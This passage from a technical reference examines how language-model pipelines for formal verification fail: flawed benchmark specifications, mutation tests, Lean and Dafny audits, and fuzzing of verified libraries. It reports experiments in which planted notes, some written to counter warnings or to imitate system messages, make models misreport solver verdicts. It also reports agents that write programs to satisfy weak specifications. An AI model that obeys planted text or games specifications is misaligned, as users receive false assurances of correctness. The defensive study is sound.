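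| VeriContest, LeetCode tasks | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures, but the experiment cannot show how many. A mistake in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the testing software or in the expected answers would also make a verified program fail. The percentages leave out weak specifications whose programs happened to be correct.

VeriContest's more direct test, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. For example, a postcondition for "return the largest number" that requires only that the result be at least 0 is too weak. For the list 5, 3, 7, it accepts the wrong answer 0 as well as the right answer 7.

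Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's full set of checks, including Post2Exe and a comparison of preconditions, to the 1,316 programs that had been verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed every check. A correct program with a valid proof can therefore have a specification that an incorrect program could also satisfy.

An executable postcondition can be tested only on the answers supplied. If every wrong answer in the test set is negative, the postcondition "the result is at least 0" passes because it rejects them all, even though it would accept any wrong answer that isn't negative. Some postconditions cannot run as programs, for instance those that make a claim about all integers.

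### Proving two specifications equivalent

Two people who independently translate the same request into a specification are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, so comparing their specifications can reveal errors in both. CLEVER, a Lean benchmark with 161 programming tasks adapted from HumanEval, uses this idea to score language models. A model writes a specification from the informal description without seeing the benchmark's human-written one, then has to prove that the two are equivalent.

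In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used the same procedure to check the references. They gave CLEVER to three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not prove an equivalence was supposed to explain why. For example, it could show that the two specifications disagree about the empty list, then consult the description to decide which was wrong.

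The audit classified 81 of the 161 entries as flawed. In 80, the fault was in the reference specification, and in the other it was in a helper function that the specification used. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

More than half of the faulty references misused Lean's notation. The most common pattern, in 15 entries, confused a condition with a requirement. One task asks for 2ⁿ modulo p, which makes sense only if p is positive. The two versions below differ in one connective:

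```
intended:   p > 0  →  result = 2^n % p
reference:  p > 0  ∧  result = 2^n % p
```

When p is 0, the intended version requires nothing, but the reference still requires p to be positive, so no program can satisfy it for every input. Missing brackets caused faults in another 12 entries. Others had the wrong meaning altogether. For example, one specification for encrypting a text shifted the letters in the wrong direction.

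Other methods had found far fewer of these errors. Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs and flagged 18 entries. When asked to write and verify programs, Claude reported a faulty specification in 44 of the flawed entries but produced verified programs for 34 others. An agent that can see a weak specification can write a program to fit it, which has the same effect as specification hacking in training.

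The flaws had made models look much worse than they were. CLEVER's original evaluation reported one complete success in 161 tasks. On the 78 entries whose references and other fixed parts were sound, the agents based on Claude and GPT-5.4 wrote verified programs for 70 and 72, respectively. These agents were also newer and had more time, so correcting the benchmark explains only part of the improvement. One of the excluded tasks had no realistic chance of success, because proving its program correct would essentially have required proving the Collatz conjecture.

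Comparison with a single reference also rejects good specifications. Sosso and colleagues found 13 entries in which the agent's specification and the reference followed different but defensible readings of the task. One task asks for a root of a polynomial. The agents' specifications required an exact root, as the description does, while the reference accepted an approximation, which is not in the description. No program can meet the exact requirement for every polynomial, because it has to return a fraction and x³ + 2 has no rational root.

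### How an equivalence proof can fail to help

In seven runs, an agent proved its specification equivalent to a flawed reference. In three of these, the agent had made the same mistake as the reference's author. In one of the three, the task was to multiply the last digits of two integers, and both specifications mishandled negative numbers. In two more runs, the agent's specification used the same faulty helper function as the reference.

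The last two equivalences were vacuous. CLEVER's theorem has this form, where f is a program, x is an input, and P and Q are the two specifications:

```
for every f:
  (for every x, P(f, x))  if and only if  (for every x, Q(f, x))
```

Suppose that no output satisfies P for the empty list, and that no output satisfies Q for a list with one element. Then no program meets either specification on all inputs, so both sides of the theorem are false for every f. The theorem is therefore true, because two false statements are logically equivalent. The proof would still hold if P and Q required opposite results for all other lists.

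Sosso and colleagues propose two repairs. The theorem could compare P and Q separately for each input, which would expose the disagreement about the empty list. Alternatively, the benchmark could require a program that provably satisfies each specification. This would rule out impossible postconditions, but not preconditions that can never hold.

No form of the theorem can detect an error that both specifications contain. If an agent and the human author misread a description in the same way, the proof succeeds and the entry counts as sound in the audit, so the true number of flawed entries may be higher than 81. The official list of flaws came from Claude's runs. GPT-5.4 and Kimi provided some independent confirmation, between them attributing the fault to the reference in 77 of the 81 entries.

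A team that wants independent specifications should choose authors who are likely to make different mistakes and keep them from seeing each other's work. Two language models trained on similar text may make the same misreading, and planted text in a document they both consult could mislead both.

### Does the specification determine the answer?

A team with only one specification can still test how much freedom it leaves. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines four possibilities. Let P(x) mean that the input x satisfies the precondition, and Q(x, y) that the output y satisfies the postcondition for x.

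- A specification is **strong** if at least one input satisfies P and each such input has exactly one output that satisfies Q.
- It is **weak** if some input that satisfies P has more than one such output.
- It is **vacuous** if no input satisfies P.
- It is **infeasible** if some input satisfies P but has no output that satisfies Q.

Their tool, DafnyCert, tries to prove that a specification is strong by calling the method twice on the same input. For the `Max` method from the beginning of this reference, a simplified version of the test is:

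```
method MaxTwice(a: array<int>) returns (m1: int, m2: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures m1 == m2
{
  m1 := Max(a);
  m2 := Max(a);
}
```

The two results are obviously equal when the program runs. But when one Dafny method calls another, the verifier uses only the called method's specification and ignores its code. Dafny can therefore prove that `m1` equals `m2` only if the specification allows a single answer. For `Max`, the argument is short:

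1. The second postcondition says that `m1` is an element of the list.
2. The first postcondition says that no element exceeds `m2`, so `m1` is at most `m2`.
3. The same argument with the results exchanged shows that `m2` is at most `m1`, so they are equal.

Without the second postcondition, `m1` could be 7 and `m2` could be 100 for the list 5, 3, 7, and the proof would fail. But a failed proof does not show that a specification is weak, because Dafny may fail to find a valid proof that exists.

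To prove weakness, DafnyCert looks for another program that satisfies the same specification but gives a different answer. One benchmark method, `AddMinimumRungs`, calculates how many rungs a ladder needs so that no gap exceeds a given distance. Its only postcondition is this:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

DafnyCert replaced the method's body with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted the new version too. The tool then ran both versions on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum distance of 1. The original returned 462 and the replacement returned 0. Readers can repeat both verifications and both runs, so they don't have to trust DafnyCert's search, but they still have to trust Dafny and the program that validates the evidence.

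Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, Dafny-Synthesis and VeriEquivBench. It classified 91.3% of the specifications automatically, and the team classified the rest with further work. In total, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak. This ratio is not a good guide to Dafny code in general, because VeriEquivBench contains many intentionally weak specifications.

Among the VeriEquivBench files with a single method, DafnyCert found that 252 of the 359 specifications the benchmark labelled strong (70.2%) were weak. These labels recorded which step of an automatic process had produced a specification, and nobody had assessed its strength. People assigned the labels in Dafny-Synthesis, and those labels were much more accurate. DafnyCert disagreed with 20 of 218, but in 19 of those the person had judged a weak specification to be strong.

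A strong specification can still express the wrong intention. In the one remaining disagreement, the specification allowed exactly one answer for each input, but not the answer the task description called for. The human label of "weak" was sensible, even though the specification was strong by Silva and colleagues' definition.

Weakness in a specification is not always a fault. If a user asks for the position of the largest number in a list and that number occurs twice, both positions are correct, and a good specification should allow either.

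DafnyCert can also miss a vacuous specification. To check for vacuity, it adds the claim `false` to the end of the test and rejects the specification if Dafny can prove this claim. If Dafny cannot detect that the precondition is contradictory, the vacuous specification passes as strong.

### Mutation

DafnyCert's search for alternative programs is a form of mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program and checks whether the verifier still accepts it. An accepted change suggests that the specification does not constrain the part that changed. Silva and colleagues report that another tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug let an incorrect program pass.

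The crudest mutation, which replaces the entire body of a method with default values such as 0, exposed about 69% of the 431 weak specifications in one sample. It needed only 0.6% of the altered programs that the full set of mutations generated. Anyone who trains a model on Dafny tasks could run this test on each specification beforehand, and it would have rejected the cowbell task.

Mutation scores are much less reliable without a further check. Some changes do not affect what a program does, and the verifier rightly accepts them. DafnyCert resorted to mutation scores for 324 methods that it could not settle automatically. Of these, 72 had strong specifications, but the verifier had accepted at least one harmless change for 61 of them. Another 21 had weak specifications, but the verifier rejected every change that the tool tried. DafnyCert therefore runs the original and changed programs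 and looks for an input on which they differ.

### Review by models and people

None of these tests can determine what the user meant, so a person or a program has to compare the formal statement with the request. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to do this for 92 problems with known errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its reports were correct. GPT-5.2 found 91%, and 24% of its reports were correct.

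These figures may understate the models' usefulness. Each prompt asked about one category of error, so a report of a real fault under the wrong category counted as false. The models recognized the use of a wrong definition fairly often but did badly on translations that had all the right parts in the wrong logical arrangement.

The agents in the CLEVER audit wrongly flagged far fewer sound references. GPT-5.4 and Kimi wrongly flagged eight of 80, and five of those eight were among the entries with several defensible readings. The two studies used different models and problems, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the CLEVER agents also had to attempt a proof, and a failed proof often leads to a specific input on which two specifications disagree. A reviewer can check such an input much more easily than a general opinion that a formula looks wrong.

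Human review has also failed. People wrote CLEVER's reference specifications, and half were flawed. Reviewers can use their time better if tools give them concrete cases to judge. Few people would notice a missing clause by reading the ladder specification, but it is easy to see that zero is the wrong number of rungs to add to a ladder whose only rung is at height 463.

The original problem can also be wrong. One ProverBench problem gives the general solution of an equation but swaps two quantities in the formula. A faithful translation would be a false theorem, and two independent translators who copied the formula correctly would agree on it.

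## Controlled attacks on the language-model steps

The faulty specifications that the audits found arose without any attack. In other experiments, researchers deliberately change a language model's input, keep the checker correct, and see whether the final answer changes. These experiments test the two steps that a proof does not cover: translating the request into logic and reporting the verdict.

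### How a correct verdict reaches the user reversed

Of the pipeline's three steps, formalization, decision and narration, Huang and Deng attacked only narration. They kept the formula and the solver's verdict correct.

The solver receives a description of a violation, so "unsatisfiable" is good news. Suppose a system releases a payment if a manager (x) or a director (y) has approved it, and the user asks whether it can ever release one that neither has approved. Such a payment would have to satisfy this formula, which Huang and Deng use as their own small example:

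```
(x or y) and not x and not y
```

No values of x and y satisfy it. The solver correctly returns "unsatisfiable", which means that the safety property holds. Now an attacker places a note beside the result, claiming that the solver used an outdated formula and that the real one is satisfiable. The model can respond in three ways:

| Behaviour | Verdict the model repeats | Conclusion the user reads |
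|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Unsatisfiable | The property holds |
| Stealthy failure | Unsatisfiable | The property does not hold |
| Compliant failure | Satisfiable | The property does not hold |

The opposite reversal is more dangerous. If the solver finds a violation and the model reports that the property holds, the user may release an unsafe program. Huang and Deng's success rates combine both kinds of reversal.

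The experiment used small formulas with 8 or 10 variables, half of them satisfiable. Z3 decided each formula, and a separate program confirmed the verdict by testing the solution or, if there was none, by trying every combination of values. The researchers then had five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters report the verdicts. Each answer had to end with the verdict and the conclusion on separate lines, so the researchers could see which had changed.

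Without planted text, the only errors were four reversed answers from Llama-3.1-8B, out of 240. Huang and Deng then tried four kinds of planted text, which they put in a comment inside the formula or in a note beside the result. They either openly told the model what to report or presented the false conclusion as a correction or an established fact. Each kind reversed between 47% and 71% of the answers. The table also shows the results when the researchers warned the model about such text.

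| Model | Reversed without a warning | Reversed with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 28% | 1% |
| All five | 61% | 14% |

A model may be robust to one kind of pressure but vulnerable to another. In a separate test, the user claimed to have worked out by hand the opposite of the verified verdict. gpt-oss-20B never contradicted the verdict in this test, although it was the most vulnerable to planted text. Llama contradicted it in 62% of runs.

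Huang and Deng argue that the models were not simply obeying commands, because one of the most successful texts contained no imperative. This argument is weak, since that text politely asked the model to phrase its summary in a particular way.

The warning told the models that the formula and notes were untrusted and that only the verified verdict counted. It cut reversed answers from 295 to 68 in 480 runs. But an attacker who knows about the warning can write text to counter it. One such note said the warning did not apply to this item and still reversed 43% of the answers. Another, written to look like a system message, reversed 22%.

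These rates do not apply to the strongest current models, which Huang and Deng did not test. The planted texts were also short and fixed, so a more patient attacker might do better against the same models.

### Renamed symbols

Changing a model's input can also affect its proofs. If the model then finds fewer proofs, the pipeline becomes less useful but remains sound, because the checker rejects the failed attempts.

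Li's experiment with renamed symbols shows this outcome clearly. The Natural Number Game is a Lean tutorial that builds up arithmetic from a few axioms. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, replaced the names of its definitions, axioms and theorems with random strings. With invented names, the change looks roughly like this:

```
original:  theorem add_comm (a b : MyNat) : add a b = add b a
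renamed:   theorem q7xw     (a b : Tz)    : k3v a b = k3v b a
```

Both versions have the same logical structure, so renaming the symbols turns a proof of one into a proof of the other. But a model can no longer tell from the name that `k3v` means addition and has to work this out from the axioms.

Li gave five models the 68 problems at six levels of noise, from the original names to completely random ones, with five attempts per problem at each level. Lean checked every proof. All five models took significantly longer with renamed symbols. Accuracy fell significantly for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not for GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

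The test may have missed a small drop in the last three models. Some of the delay may also come from the extra tokens a model needs to read and write random characters. Partly garbled names sometimes caused more trouble than random ones, and Li suggests that the remaining fragments misled the models.

An attacker could use renaming to waste a prover's time, but not to make Lean accept a false theorem. Misleading names are more dangerous to a reader. If a definition called `isSorted` is true of every list, Lean uses the definition, but a person or model reviewing the specification may assume from the name that it checks whether a list is sorted.

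### Paraphrased statements

Paraphrasing the informal statement tests translation more directly. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, found that it can help or hurt. On Lean problems, when Claude wrote the paraphrases, the share of translations that compiled at the first attempt rose from 37% to 47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fell from 10% to 7% for GPT-4o-mini.

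Moore and Shah had the models write these paraphrases from the formal statements, which may have made them easier to translate back. Moore and Shah also measured meaning with BLEU, a score that counts shared word sequences, so their results provide little information about wrong translations. A formula can share nearly all its words with the correct one and still mean the opposite.

Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, used fixed rewording rules instead, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". They then tried to prove that the formal statements from the two wordings were equivalent. They report that 19% to 56% of the pairs were equivalent, depending on the model and the benchmark.

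This range does not fit their other figures. For the four models with published counts, both translations compiled in only 7% to 21% of the pairs. A pair counts as inconsistent if either translation fails to compile, so consistency for those models should be at most 21%.

Feng and colleagues' main conclusion is better supported. Most failures came from code that Lean rejected, often because the model had used a library definition that doesn't exist. When both translations compiled, they were usually equivalent. Paraphrasing therefore mainly made the models less useful. But as in the CLEVER audit, two equivalent translations can share a mistake.

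### A proof of a different statement

The worse outcome is a valid proof of a statement the user did not make. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed a single number, symbol or proof step in problems from two mathematical benchmarks, then checked whether seven models translated the edited text or restored the original.

Take the claim that x² − 6x + 10 is at least 1 for every real number x. It is true, because the expression equals (x − 3)² + 1. If an edit changes the 1 to a 2, the claim becomes false, but a model that recognizes the problem may "correct" it:

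```
requested:  ∀ x : ℝ, x^2 - 6*x + 10 ≥ 2    -- false when x = 3
restored:   ∀ x : ℝ, x^2 - 6*x + 10 ≥ 1    -- true
```

Lean would accept a proof of the second statement. A user who sees only "proved" would then believe the first.

When the edit was in the statement, Gemini-3.1-Pro restored the original in 73% to 86% of the outputs that clearly matched either the original or the edited version. ProofBridge, a much smaller model trained for such translation, followed about 79% of the edits on miniF2F, so the edits were possible to follow.

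Gui and colleagues labelled each output by whether it contained the edited or the original content, even if the code did not compile, so these percentages are not rates of false certification. The benchmark problems may also have been in Gemini's training data, which would make it more likely to restore the original content. An ordinary request may carry less of this risk, but an attacker can choose a request that closely resembles a famous theorem.

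The models handled edits to the informal proof even worse. The five models not built for this task followed only 6.3% of number and symbol edits on average. When Gui and colleagues deleted the reason for a step, most models supplied one. This is useful if the goal is to prove the theorem. But if the user wants to know whether their own argument is valid, Lean's acceptance is misleading, because Lean has checked a different argument.

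The instructions may partly explain this behaviour. Gui and colleagues asked for Lean code that compiles, which favours repairing a mistake over preserving it.

None of these translation studies planted instructions in the text to be translated. Huang and Deng show that such instructions can control the report, but they held the formula fixed, so their success rates cannot be applied to translation.

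### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a pipeline of this kind to companies that want to check a chatbot's answers against their own rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026), customers upload a document, such as a human resources policy, and the service translates it into formal rules and variables. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI systems for finance, reports that the service uses a language model to translate text into SMT-LIB, a standard input format for SMT solvers.

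Suppose the policy says that full-time employees qualify for parental leave after one year. A translation might produce this rule:

```
isFullTime and yearsOfService >= 1  implies  qualifiesForLeave
```

If the chatbot tells a full-time employee with three years of service that they do not qualify, the answer contradicts the rule. But the rule does not mention part-time employees, so an answer saying they qualify is consistent with it, even if the company meant to exclude them.

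AWS gives customers two ways to find such mistakes. Each rule now has a reference to the passage it came from, and the service can also write test questions and answers (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025). It bases these tests on the uploaded document, so a misreading of the document could affect both the rules and the tests. Someone who knows the policy still has to check the expected answers.

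In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules, but the mathematics can guarantee only that the translated answer is consistent with the translated rules. AWS also states that automated reasoning needs precise, formal rules and cannot handle ambiguous situations.

An accuracy percentage for such a product measures how often its verdicts were right on a particular set of questions. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the check approves all 1,000, it is 98% accurate but catches none of the wrong answers. The relevant figure for soundness is instead the share of wrong answers that the check approves, which is 100% in this example.

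AWS's documentation lists "No prompt injection protection" among the limitations and explains that the service validates manipulated input as received. If an employee falsely writes that their contract counts as full-time, an answer based on this claim can be consistent with every rule. AWS recommends adding its content filters, which try to detect and block such attacks. Filters do not provide the guarantee that a proof does, and Huang and Deng's experiment shows how an attacker can adapt to a known defence.

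### Defences for translation

One defence is to restrict the language that the model writes. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), the model translates a requirement into an intermediate language, and an ordinary program converts the result into temporal logic, which expresses claims such as "the alarm always follows the fault". This prevents the model from making mistakes in the final conversion, but it can still write the wrong sentence in the intermediate language, which the program will then convert into the wrong formula.

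*NeuroNL2LTL* also reports that training with rewards from the symbolic program improved semantic equivalence by more than 30% relative to training on examples alone. The training used GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek's prover, so the model could again learn to exploit a flaw in the reward.

Strict syntax also gives little assurance about meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a test in which 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations into a planning language had valid syntax but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

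*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) combines two kinds of review for rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies. A deterministic tool rejects syntax errors, contradictions and vacuous rules, and a language model judges whether the remaining rules match the agent's instructions. Planted text cannot make the deterministic tool accept a contradictory rule, but it could still mislead both the model that writes the rules and the model that judges them if they read the same document.

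Another possibility is to verify the translation itself. *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives possible logical readings of a sentence through linguistic analysis and certifies a translation only if it is equivalent to one of them. If the check is inconclusive, the system abstains. The certificate depends on every derived reading being an acceptable interpretation of the sentence.

Even if this assumption holds, the certified reading may not be the one the user intended. "An administrator approves every payment" can mean that each payment has some administrator who approves it, or that a single administrator approves them all. *FOL-Proof* could correctly certify either, so a user who needs the second meaning still has to check which one it certified.

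*interwhen* (2026) has a language model turn a policy into a program that checks an AI agent's actions, such as whether a refund goes to the right account, and then uses Lean to verify the program. A Lean proof can show that the program meets a formal specification, but not that the specification matches the policy's English text.

A team without a verified translator can translate the request several times and require the results to be equivalent. It should compare the formulas themselves, not just the solver's verdicts. For instance, "if x then y" and "x and y" are both satisfiable, but only the first is true when x is false. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites work on detecting wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

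Repeated translation works best against random mistakes. It can be inefficient because, even without an attack, translations often fail to compile or are hard to prove equivalent. It is also weak against a consistent bias. If a model recognizes an altered version of a famous theorem and restores the original each time, all its translations will agree on the wrong statement.

A simple program could catch some of these errors by comparing the numbers and inequality signs in the request with those in the formal statement. In the earlier example, it would detect that a 2 had become a 1. Some correct translations would also produce mismatches, such as one that writes "half" as 1/2, so the program should flag mismatches for review instead of rejecting them all.

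### Showing the verdict directly

For reporting, a much stronger defence exists. Huang and Deng compare three ways to monitor an answer automatically:

| The monitor compares | Reversed answers it misses |
|---|---|
| The repeated verdict with the solver's verdict | Those that repeat the verdict correctly |
| The conclusion with the repeated verdict | Those that reverse both |
| The conclusion with the solver's verdict | None |

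The gap in the first row is large. Without the warning, 57% of the reversed answers repeated the solver's verdict correctly, and with the warning 53% still did. The last monitor catches everything, but it has to derive the right conclusion from the verdict to make the comparison, so it could simply print that conclusion instead.

Huang and Deng recommend this. If a fixed program prints "the property holds" for a verified "unsatisfiable", planted text cannot change the conclusion, whichever model the pipeline uses. The guarantee requires a correct formula and verdict. The user must also be able to tell the program's output from the model's, because a model could write a line that looks like an official result, much as a malicious script could imitate a theorem in Candle's ordinary terminal output.

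AWS's service provides some of the information such a display needs. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckRule* describes a record that identifies the rule applied in a check and the policy version that contains the rule. An application could show that rule next to the verdict instead of asking a model to describe it.

A fixed message cannot explain a complicated specification, though. Huang and Deng warn that their guarantee no longer holds when the verdict does not determine the answer. A program can still produce much of the explanation in such cases. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) represent the requests that a cloud access policy allows as a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that accepts or rejects strings. A language model then helps to simplify the description.

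The tool reached a mean similarity score of 0.93 on 746 policies. In a user study, it raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest task. The descriptions are not exact, so they work better as an aid for reviewing a policy than as a replacement for the formal verdict.

### How much adversarial testing exists

In a survey of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for AI agents, Dantas and colleagues write that adversarial evaluation of the end-to-end pipeline is "systematically absent". Of the seven systems they compare, they credit only LlamaFirewall, Meta's set of security filters for agents, with an explicit adversarial evaluation.

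The claim would be too strong if it covered individual steps, because Huang and Deng attacked narration, including with texts written to defeat a known defence. Their paper came after the survey's main search in May 2026 and concerns solvers in general, not agents' plans. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their survey's search in September, three reviewers agreed that the first search had missed ten eligible papers it should have found.

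The claim about the whole pipeline is still consistent with the experiments described here. Moore and Shah, Feng and colleagues, and Gui and colleagues tested translation with paraphrases or edits that nobody had optimized to deceive a particular model. Huang and Deng assumed a correct translation. A full test would plant text in the source document, have a model translate the document and report the verdict, and count how often the user receives a false assurance. It would also need to record where each failure began, because printing the verdict directly, instead of having a model report it, cannot correct a wrong formula.

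## Tests of verified programs in use

Even when the specification is right and the user sees the true verdict, a verified program can still fail when it runs on a real computer and reads untrusted files and messages. Most of the failures that researchers found in testing such programs were in the code around the proofs. In one cryptographic library, they also reported errors in the specifications and in unchecked proofs.

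### Fuzzing lean-zip

lean-zip is a Lean implementation of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs. One of the main theorems amounts to this:

```
decompress(compress(data)) = data     for any data smaller than 1 GiB
```

This theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed, but an attacker can send any bytes. A pair of functions that copy the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. lean-zip's other proofs cover parts of the compression format, such as its checksums.

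In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the Collatz forgery to a short proof of `False`, had Claude search lean-zip for bugs. He describes the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on kirancodes.me. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. He also removed the optional links to the original C library.

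Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the program, including ZIP extraction and gzip decompression. It also wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 runs, four inputs crashed the program. The more serious of the two bugs was a heap overflow, which means that a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved:

1. A 156-byte ZIP file gives the size of its compressed contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in the field.
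2. lean-zip's archive parser passes this number to Lean's runtime as the number of bytes to read.
3. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. The sum is too large for 64 bits and wraps around to 23.
4. The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then reads the file into them, with a limit of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes.

The other bug was a denial of service in the same parser. If the size recorded in a file is several exabytes, the program tries to reserve more memory than the computer has and crashes, even though the size calculation does not wrap around. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the recorded size with the actual file.

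Lean (2026) fixed the overflow in version 4.29.1 on 14 April, and the release notes for 4.28.1 list the same fix on the same day. The runtime now reports an out-of-memory error when such a calculation overflows. The fix protects other Lean programs too but does not add the missing size check to lean-zip's parser.

Neither bug contradicts what had been proved about lean-zip. The archive parser had no theorems, and the runtime is C++ code that Lean's proofs assume to be correct. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the Lean code itself, partly because Lean manages memory automatically and guards array access even in programs without theorems. The tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they would probably have missed a file that decompressed to the wrong contents. The round-trip theorem rules out that error for files lean-zip has compressed.

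Some programmers rightly objected that the post's title implied a flaw in the proof. But Gopinathan was right to answer that the whole compiled program is a fair target, because a user whose money is stolen through a buffer overflow is harmed even if the fault was in the runtime. Critics also argued that a runtime bug matters less than a kernel bug, which could invalidate proofs. However, Lean's kernel depends on the same runtime, and the reference-counter overflow that Daniel Selsam reported later in 2026 could produce a proof of `False`.

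### Two earlier studies

Gopinathan compares his result with a 2011 test of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like its source. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues used Csmith to test whether compilers translated C programs correctly. They found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimizer in about six years of processor time, but found bugs in the optimizer of every other compiler they tested.

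Tests found six translation errors in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at the time. In one of them, the compiler treated a comparison of signed numbers as unsigned, so −1 became a very large positive number. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover conversions between signed and unsigned numbers.

CompCert's proof also relied on an incomplete model of the processor. The PowerPC instruction that reserves memory for a function has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model omitted this limit. The compiler could therefore produce an instruction with a number too large to fit, and the assembler then rejected it.

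Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Such a system keeps data consistent across several computers even if some of them fail. The three systems were IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and the study found 16 bugs in total:

| Component | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 |
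| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The study found no errors in the verified protocols. Fonseca and colleagues then built tests for the edges of a verified system that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Both studies led to better tools or wider proofs, but newer projects still have similar gaps. lean-zip's archive parser was unverified in 2026, much as CompCert's front end had been in 2011.

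### The libcrux dispute

libcrux is a cryptographic library written in Rust. Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, described how they proved part of it correct. ML-KEM is a standard method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. Their tool hax translates Rust into F*, a language whose verifier uses the Z3 solver. An older README introduced libcrux as "the formally verified crypto library".

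In February 2026, the security company Symbolic Software criticized such descriptions in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*. The paper's first findings were in unverified code. In one, a verified decryption function correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but the wrapper around it treated the error as fatal, so a single such message could crash the program.

A later post, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026), described a useless safety check in the library's code for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature is invalid if it contains a number whose absolute value is 130,994 or more. libcrux compared these numbers with 262,066, but the format cannot hold anything above 131,072, so the check never rejected a signature. A dishonest signer could produce a signature that libcrux accepted and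 other implementations rejected. The developers had not verified this module, and they fixed it in March.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, which develops libcrux, responded on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He agreed that verified libraries still need testing and review. He described libcrux as a young, pre-release library that was only partly verified, and wrote that so far "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

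Bhargavan also described nine years of experience with HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified F*. His team had twice found errors in its specifications. More often, users had found bugs in its 1,800 lines of unverified C, for instance when they ran the library on a platform the developers had not tested.

**The specification errors.** Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* answered with three errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs. (The current title refers to a company that Cryspen spun off in June to take over its cryptographic engineering, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).) One error was in the rule for decompression. ML-KEM shortens numbers below 3,329 to d bits and later expands them again, rounding to the nearest whole number. To round a division by 2ᵈ, a program adds half of 2ᵈ and then rounds down. The specification always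 added 1,664 instead:

```
specification:  (3329 * x + 1664)    / 2^d
standard:       (3329 * x + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d
```

For d = 4 and x = 1, the specification gives 312 and the standard gives 208. Of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses, the two formulas disagree on every input for 1, 4, 5 and 10, and on 640 of the 2,048 inputs for 11. Symbolic Software incorrectly says that they disagree on every input for all five. Testing the specification on all 3,122 inputs for these values would have taken almost no time and would have revealed its error.

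The Rust code used the correct formula, so users got the right results. But the code did not match the wrong specification, so a complete proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. The mistake went unnoticed because the build settings made F* admit (accept without checking) the proofs in the module that connected the code to this specification. A missing step in the specification of encryption also went unnoticed because of the unchecked proofs in this module.

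The third error was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit, although a 12-bit number can be as large as 4,095. By default, the build accepted proofs in a group of slow modules without checking them, and this lemma was in one of those modules. libcrux's status page listed the module as fully verified, although a comment in the module's file called the checking "lax".

Bhargavan writes that all the code must pass verification again before the developers merge any change. Symbolic Software replies that none of the project's automated runs turned on the setting that would check the slow modules. Both statements can be literally true if the automated runs used the default settings and counted admitted proofs as passed.

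The developers' claim that there were no bugs in verified code may still hold, depending on what counts as verified code. None of the three errors changed what the Rust program did, but they undermined the claim that it had been proved correct. Bhargavan's post appeared before these findings and does not address them.

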